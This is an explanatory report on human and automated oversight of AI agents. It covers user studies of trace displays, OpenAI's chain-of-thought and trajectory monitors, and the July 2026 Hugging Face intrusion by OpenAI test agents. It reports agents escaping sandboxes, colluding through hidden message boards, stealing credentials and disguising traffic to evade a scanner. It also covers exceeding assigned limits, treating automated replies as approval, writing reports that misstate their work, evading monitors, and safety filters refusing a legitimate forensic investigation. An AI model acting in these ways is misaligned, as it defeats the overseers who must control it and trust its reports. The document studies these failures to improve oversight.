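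### Three shorter displays

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. Each linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted. For the aquarium question, they work roughly like this:

- The *flowchart* shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, from looking up ticket prices to calculating the saving.
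- The *citation* display is a short paragraph with the answer and the reasons for it. Clicking an underlined phrase, such as the price of a pass, opens the screenshot behind it.
- The *specification* is a checklist of requirements, such as finding a price for each child, followed by the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family lives outside Washington and brings no guests.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs, with the full trace still available. Each design had its own three questions. The agent had answered two of them wrongly and one correctly.

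| | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist's lead is uncertain because the first column represents 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and the questions differed between designs. The marking also differed, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a response to both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other designs. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

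The checklist may have helped partly because it led people to check the original trace more often. Participants consulted the trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant said that the checklist broke the context into pieces. The extra reading probably also explains some of the extra time people took with the checklist.

The time spent checking matters because an agent is supposed to save time. Before each question, participants guessed how long they would take to answer it without the agent. For the checklist questions, they guessed about seven minutes on average, and checking the agent's answer took nearly nine. Thinking aloud and typing their reasons slowed them down, but even so, they might have done as well to look up the answer themselves.

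### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The final study tested a new display built around the checklist. It kept the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the text or screenshot that supported it. A green tick marked a requirement as complete, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants could continue. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the second row of the table follow from the averages in the paper.

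| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Mean time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose with the new display only because people stopped rejecting right answers, which they had done twice with the old display. They did not catch more errors. The pooled transparency experiments with short advice had a similar result.

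The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the old display, people who had accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who had accepted a right one, but with the new display the two groups were about equally confident. Judging by these averages, if a company asked reviewers to pass their doubtful approvals to a colleague, the rule would flag some of the missed errors under the old display and do little under the new one.

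Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish *perceived oversight*, which is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked an agent's work, from *effective oversight*, which is whether they found and fixed the fault. The new display seems to have increased only perceived oversight.

These results are all uncertain because the study was small. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report each difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

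| | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to catch an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display could therefore have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for time runs from about 95 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The last two intervals treat every answer as independent, although the same 12 people gave several each, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The 13 errors people caught may have differed between the two displays, which makes the times harder to compare.

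The participants again worked for a large technology company and had used agents before, so people with less experience might do worse. They could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. The researchers suggest that this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday work.

### Why a sensible process reassures people

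In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a good plan and carry out one step badly. For the aquarium question, the right plan is to look up the prices, add them and compare the totals, and that plan looks just as reasonable if the agent invents the youth price.

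Seeing the process does help people notice a missing step. For one question, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes that people with children had recommended. A participant caught the error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children. An invented price is harder to find this way, because the flowchart still includes the step where the agent looked for the price.

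Evidence also reassured some people into accepting a wrong answer, because they could see supporting material for everything they had thought to check. In the final study, participants often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In the aquarium answer, for example, the arithmetic could be correct but based on a guess.

Agents leave most of their actions out of their summaries. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Counting only the types of action, a language model that read just the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

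A report that omits steps is not necessarily faulty. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents in *HANSEL* and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps such as loading home pages and abandoned searches. But a reader can't tell from a thin report whether the missing steps matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not the developer later had to correct it. They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. A developer who remembers the plan may find such a report especially convincing.

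People don't keep reading every step for long. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped an agent's displayed reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants on average liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who were asked rated it the most useful for checking an answer.

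### Looking up a fact and judging an answer

Other new displays have produced larger improvements, but mostly on an easier task. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office, each with a timeline, file previews and terminal output. Eight people used it to answer questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, so they knew from the questions where to look.

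*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a connected diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and inspect it. Six people used the adapted version and six read ordinary logs. Both groups answered questions about one run, then looked for the software bug that had made two other runs fail.

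The table also includes two studies in which people had to judge the agent's answer. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL, a tool that shows live copies of the web pages an agent relied on, with the agent's search filters still in place. The 14 participants in their study had five minutes per question and had to correct the agent if it was wrong.

| Study | What people had to do | Time, old → new display | Success, old → new display |
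|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Look up facts about a run | 145 → 90 seconds | 80% → 93% |
| Yan and colleagues | Say what happened, where it failed and why | 100 → 44 seconds | 76% → 95% |
| Hutter and Pradel | Answer 14 questions about a run | 25-minute limit | 64% → 67% |
| Hutter and Pradel | Find the bug behind a failed run | 12-minute limit | 2 of 12 → 6 of 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct a wrong answer | 168 → 130 seconds (all questions answered correctly) | 61% → 68% |
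| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Catch a wrong answer | 271 → 230 seconds | 54% → 54% |

The first two rows show large gains in both speed and accuracy, although part of AgentGUI's gain in accuracy comes from one participant who scored 50 per cent with the old display. In the last two rows, people were also faster, but their accuracy improved little or not at all. HANSEL's improvement was from 17 to 19 corrected answers out of 28, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

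This makes sense because the answer to a lookup question is already in the record, and a tidier display makes it faster to find. To judge whether an agent was right, people have to compare the record with something outside it, such as the aquarium's real prices or what the family wanted. VibeTrace's red marks are based only on the record. In one long run, a user found three red steps. The first was a temporary refusal from a search service and had done no harm, but the other two explained why the agent never produced the web page he had asked for. If an agent invented a ticket price, though, it would get no error message, so there would be nothing to mark in red.

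AgentStepper offers the best evidence that a display can improve judgement as well as speed. In one of the failed runs, a tool reported that it had changed the code, but a bug had stopped the change from taking effect. AgentStepper compares the code before and after each step, so users could see that nothing had changed without relying on the tool's report.

This result comes from small samples. For each bug, one of six people found it from the logs and three of five found it with AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel report the difference as statistically significant, but if the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five for each bug taken separately. Participants also knew that a bug had made the run fail, whereas an overseer usually has to work out first whether anything failed.

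Faster lookup still helps when time is short. At the speeds in the VibeTrace study, someone with five minutes could answer about six questions on a run instead of three. This improves oversight only if people use the saved time to ask more questions. In the final Magentic-UI study, participants finished slightly sooner on average and caught the same number of errors.

### What a better display could include

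Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted an overview from which they could open the details. Results from HANSEL suggest that good links save effort. With HANSEL, people reached 23 of their 46 correct answers without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 with ordinary source links and a list of the agent's steps. But the software that chooses HANSEL's pages missed about one in seven of those that mattered. Links also lead only to places the agent visited. One Magentic-UI participant said they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough.

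Listing the agent's assumptions would help with the aquarium question. The agent consistently assumed that the family did not live in Washington, because claiming the resident price meant ticking a box on the aquarium's website. On a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family did live there. A parent who saw either assumption written down would know at once whether it was true. Participants praised this part of the checklist, and two used it to find errors in the second study, but no study tested it separately from the rest of the display. A list of assumptions can also reassure people, just as a displayed process can, and one participant gave sensible assumptions as a reason for accepting a result.

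Listing what the agent could not find may be the easiest way to improve the display. A five-word entry such as "Youth price: not found, estimated" shows the reader where the result is weak. One participant liked the checklist best because it showed these gaps, whereas the flowchart and citations had made the results look more certain than they were.

The green ticks are riskier because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. They suspect that these ticks added to the misplaced confidence. In a working product, software would have to decide what to tick, and it could make the same mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a small language model to check whether the log supported the claims in agents' reports. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder had rejected, so they drew no conclusions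 from its judgments. A larger model might do better. A designer could also leave each requirement unticked until the person has opened the evidence, though none of these studies tried that.

Once people have found the faulty step, they need an easy way to correct it. The developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed disliked having to choose between letting a mistaken run continue and starting again. VibeTrace lets users go back to an earlier step, give a new instruction and continue from there. One user did this when an agent had built a meal-planning app in a style he didn't like. He kept the earlier discussion of features and told the agent to ask him about the design before building anything.

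In the earlier example, a checklist based on the agent's own account would show the office manager a green tick beside "no orders since 2021", which might be true of all forty deleted accounts. Ordinary software could instead query the database and add the line "300 other accounts with no orders since 2021 remain." The manager could read that in about three seconds and would then have a reason to ask why the agent chose those forty.

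## Monitoring an agent's written reasoning

The office manager's agent deleted forty accounts because they failed the import check, and it may have written that reason in its chain of thought beforehand. The manager would not have seen it, because the panel showed only a line about old orders. Software can read an agent's reasoning while the agent works and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI monitors its own agents this way, and its publications from July to September 2026 describe what the software examines and how long people have to respond. They also report that the reasoning of its newest flagship model has become less informative.

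### What OpenAI's monitor examines

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment that should have kept it off the public internet, and then posted the results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

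Many safety controls judge one action at a time, so they can miss a series of individually acceptable steps that leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of steps, called its *trajectory*. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

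OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though it gives no counts. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating may be partly due to luck.

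OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a larger monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Anything they flag goes to other AI systems, which use progressively more computing power to examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full run. These systems look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are paged.

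Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI monitored only the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and testing in which models used tools. It widened the coverage afterward. The next section describes the warnings that were missed in the intrusion.

### Up to an hour before a pause

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. The teams that receive the alert then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation (Fortune, 2026). A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detects a concern, even if everyone meets these targets. The rule rightly requires a pause when reviewers are still unsure after half an hour, without making them prove that the agent is doing harm.

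Responding within an hour would be fast enough to use Railway's 48-hour undo period, but far too slow to stop the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took seconds. The model that posted to GitHub needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so at that speed people could have stopped it only by acting on an alert from its first few attempts.

In their half hour, reviewers can read about 7,100 words at normal speed, while an agent writing as fast as Gemini 4 Carbon could produce about 112,000 in the same time. The automated stages therefore have to direct reviewers to the few passages that matter.

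Monitors also have to keep most flags from reaching human reviewers. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model it released in September, OpenAI had Astra redo the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks with simulated tool results. The monitor rated 34 of them 3 or higher on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

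The monitor rated another 13.62 per cent of the tasks, about 7,400, as severity 1 or 2. If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, the severe ones would take less than three hours and the milder ones more than 600 hours.

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra when the model has tools. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold up each action, and OpenAI warns that harm can therefore occur before it intervenes. It can automatically pause or end a conversation. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then review the action before continuing, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. For some requests through that interface, the monitor cannot connect separate calls into one trajectory. In those cases it can send an alert but cannot pause anything.

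### Aims that appear in the text first

Reading an agent's reasoning can save an investigator time when the agent's aim is unclear from its actions. The long-running model once tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what it was sending. Someone who saw only the code would have had to work out why it was so convoluted, but the model had written in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner.

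*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, gives two reasons to expect such statements. On a hard enough task, a model needs the text as working memory, much as a person needs paper for long division. On easier tasks, it may still tend to think in writing even when it doesn't need to. The authors warn that both conditions are fragile.

An agent's written reasoning matters most when an action has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. If an agent does badly at a piece of safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. A monitor doesn't need the reasoning to see that an agent has erased a database, and OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough to flag without it.

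Auditors can also use an agent's reasoning to correct a misleading record. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it could attack targets outside its assignment. Astra asked the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. An action log would show a request, a reply and then the action, and a hurried auditor could easily mistake the reply for approval.

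An agent that mentions the rules in its reasoning may still break them. In the runs most likely to lead to trouble, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in its reasoning every time, but still often exceeded them. AISI cautions that Astra also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently on real systems.

### Measuring what the text reveals

Suppose the office manager's agent had written "40 bad pc, drop, imp ok" before deleting the accounts. That note would contain the real reason, so its coverage would be good, but few managers would find it legible.

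*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a Google DeepMind paper, provides a prompt for having a language model rate the legibility and coverage of another model's reasoning. The researchers deliberately damaged some reasoning texts to check that the ratings fell, then found high scores for several leading models of 2025. A high coverage score does not establish that the reasoning is faithful, because even if a person could work out the model's answer from the text, the model may have reached it in a different way.

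Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding something that changes the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic did this by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and they could easily use the hints without writing out their working. The argument from working memory gives least reason to expect faithful reasoning in such cases.

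Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2025, measure whether a second model can answer a question about what the first one did. They use three kinds of test:

- An *intervention* test changes something, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the change influenced the answer.
- A *process* test uses a problem with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and asks which steps the model took.
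- An *outcome-property* test asks about a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score combines the monitor's catch rate with its false alarm rate:

g-mean² = catch rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero. The formula gives both rates equal weight, even when bad runs are rare. If 34 of OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks were truly severe, the first monitor would catch about 27 of them and raise more than 5,400 false alarms. The score is useful for comparing models, but a team deciding whether it can staff an alert system needs to know the false alarm rate.

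Guan and colleagues found that most leading models of late 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. Monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI has since released data and code so that other developers can report comparable results, although some tests depend on private or restricted data.

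### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. The system card gives results for monitors that saw different parts of each run:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
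| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall happened because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, and omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI attributes this to a reduced "propensity and necessity" to put reasoning into words, the two conditions that Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had called fragile.

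AISI's tests also suggest that Astra relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure is 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, but that alone would be unlikely to explain such a large gap.

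The length of the reasoning does not explain every result. On health questions testing whether a patient's opinion would influence the model, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This is the same failure as in Anthropic's hint experiments, in a much newer model. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so on these questions a reader of the answers could spot it more often than before. The wording of the reasoning also mattered. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary code cleanup.

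AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context, but a reviewer with half an hour may not have time to learn it.

Astra scores lower than Sol when a monitor reads reasoning and actions together, but this does not show that it misbehaves more. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. The monitor that counted these flags also reads reasoning and actions together, so some of the improvement could be misbehaviour that it missed. A test with decoy systems gives stronger evidence that Astra misbehaves less, because it measures what the models tried to do. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

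When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released it, arguing that the model's better behaviour matters more than the loss of visibility. The company says it will not let visibility fall below a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model is well behaved, but it has not published that limit.

### Training for readers

Rewarding models for text that people can follow might remedy Astra's terse reasoning. Two experiments from 2024, on models now several generations old, show that the outcome of such training depends heavily on what the reward measures.

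At OpenAI, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school maths problems together with a much smaller model that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned rewards for solutions that the smaller one rated as correct, but these had to be right when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. As training progressed, people checking the solutions in limited time judged the helpful ones more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately.

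Training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to check, and hurried readers made nearly twice as many mistakes on the most heavily optimised ones. But this training also made the model most accurate at maths. Training for checkability gained only about half as much accuracy, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the more common practice of training a model on human approval. Their judges had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems.

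Kirchner's helpful model received no reward for a wrong solution, however readable, and its checker had been trained on convincing but deliberately wrong solutions. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, a wrong answer that looked right to a hurried judge received the same reward as a right one.

In both experiments, the training targeted text written for a reader. Developers have since become wary of training the chain of thought in the same way, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to produce it without changing its behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI companies, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance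 of models learning to hide their intentions in this way.

Maintaining this restraint takes care, and OpenAI has had to investigate cases where it accidentally graded models' reasoning. The restraint may also not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, but the model's reasoning still became less informative. The company is now looking for ways to train models to be monitorable without teaching them to conceal things.

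### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored, though the share varies widely between tasks. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the extra computing does not delay the agent, but false alarms do. OpenAI warns customers that the system may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

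Longer reasoning slows an agent down. If an agent wrote an extra 1,000 tokens before each action at Gemini 4 Carbon's 83 tokens a second, each action would take about 12 seconds longer, and a task with 100 actions would take about 20 minutes longer. Guan and colleagues suggest that a developer can also make an agent easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it uses more compute in total.

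Keeping a model's reasoning readable canSmean giving up some techniques. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a design that runs the same layers of the network several times before producing a token, which lets the model do more computation without writing anything down. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its own reasoning text. Several of the experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

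Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. A company that does this on its own gives up efficiency, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. A shared standard would reduce that disadvantage, provided companies could check that the others were complying.

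### Raw reasoning and summaries

OpenAI's monitors read the raw chain of thought, while people outside the company often see only a summary. A summary is quicker to read and can turn compressed notes into ordinary sentences. But it can also leave things out, and the reader cannot tell whether a gap comes from the agent's reasoning or from the summary.

During AISI's tests, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs. AISI had intended to use summaries for its own monitoring in such evaluations, and warns that the gaps could undermine monitoring if they persist in ordinary use.

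Lack of access also limits what outside evaluators can compare. Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had never been able to see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing a model's raw reasoning text. Once customers and journalists can read it, the developer has a motive to train the model to produce reasoning that looks presentable, which the forum wants companies to avoid. Giving the raw text to a few evaluators under confidentiality would weaken that motive. A developer could also keep the raw text in the protected record for investigators and show everyone else a summary.

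That arrangement depends on keeping the text. Some of OpenAI's customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the company does not store their data. If the monitor stops one of their agents, OpenAI may be unable to explain to them in detail why.

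## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had stored the agents' raw reasoning but was not running its reasoning monitors on those tests. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. OpenAI realised a week later that the agents were its own.

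### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, with no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and reach the internet through it. They then used login credentials that other people had exposed online to get into Hugging Face.

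In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this unofficial message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. They found that about 95 per cent of these ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

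### Who knew what, and when

The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's report. All times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
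| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt Artifactory |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests and reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI did not know |
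| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |
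| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible |

Two weeks passed between the June alert and the first theft of data from Hugging Face. That left far more time to respond than at PocketOS, which lost its database in seconds.

Hugging Face had much less time. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that software using a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. It does not say when the first alert came. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

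OpenAI's response on 19 July shows how much an agent can do while people investigate. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. During that time, at 14:43 according to the company's timeline, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets belonging to OpenAI. If staff had paused the tests within an hour of the alert, they would have done so at least 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

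Shutting down all work involving that family of research models took much longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had done so, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

### Warnings that went no further

Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning and did not know which model was behind the attack, while OpenAI could not see what was happening on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also had no working alarm for the new message board. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

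But people at OpenAI had seen serious warnings before the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not notice for weeks that models were colluding, but OpenAI's later report says one of its teams saw signs of the problem around 26 May, two weeks after the first message. The report does not say whether that team told anyone else.

The June alert is the clearest missed opportunity. The security tool raised it about a day after the agents had gained administrator control, and the responders identified the test involved. The on-call staff let the run continue, possibly because network scanning is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. But the responders had also found messages passing between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

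On 5 July, responders treated the new break-in as a security flaw. They took Artifactory offline, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the model had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and two days after the repair, agents built another board by a different method.

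OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or its significance at that point, although its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Better logging would not have fixed this, because the company already had the information, but it had not reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

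A similar gap delayed the discovery that the two companies were investigating the same incident. When they compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and had come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the address. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, exchanging suspicious addresses could have revealed the link three days sooner.

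### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

In late July, Hugging Face published a full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which Willison (2026) called "extremely detailed". skybrian reproduces its opening in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and sorted them into roughly 6,280 groups. The actions span 108 hours, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and begin before the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems.

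The table shows how long one person would need to read this record at 30 seconds per item. The count for 11 July, the busiest day, comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| | Items | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| All recovered actions | 17,600 | 147 hours |
| Groups of actions | 6,280 | 52 hours |
| Actions on 11 July | 7,677 | 64 hours |

At 30 seconds per action, a person who started with the first action and read without a break would still have had 39 hours of reading left when the campaign ended. On 11 July the agents took an action every 11 seconds on average. To keep up, Hugging Face would have needed three people reading at all times, which means nine people working eight-hour shifts. A complicated command would probably take longer than 30 seconds to review.

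Hugging Face could cut off access before reading the full record, because a few connected alerts were enough to show that someone had broken in. It needed the full record to find out what the intruder had taken and which passwords to replace.

Hugging Face used AI agents for this work. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

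The July disclosure does not describe how staff checked the results. A stolen password might stay in use if the model dismissed a real theft as a decoy. If staff spot-checked 300 actions at random and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the model had misjudged no more than 1 per cent of the 17,600 actions. The check would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds per action. But 1 per cent is 176 actions, and a real theft could be among them.

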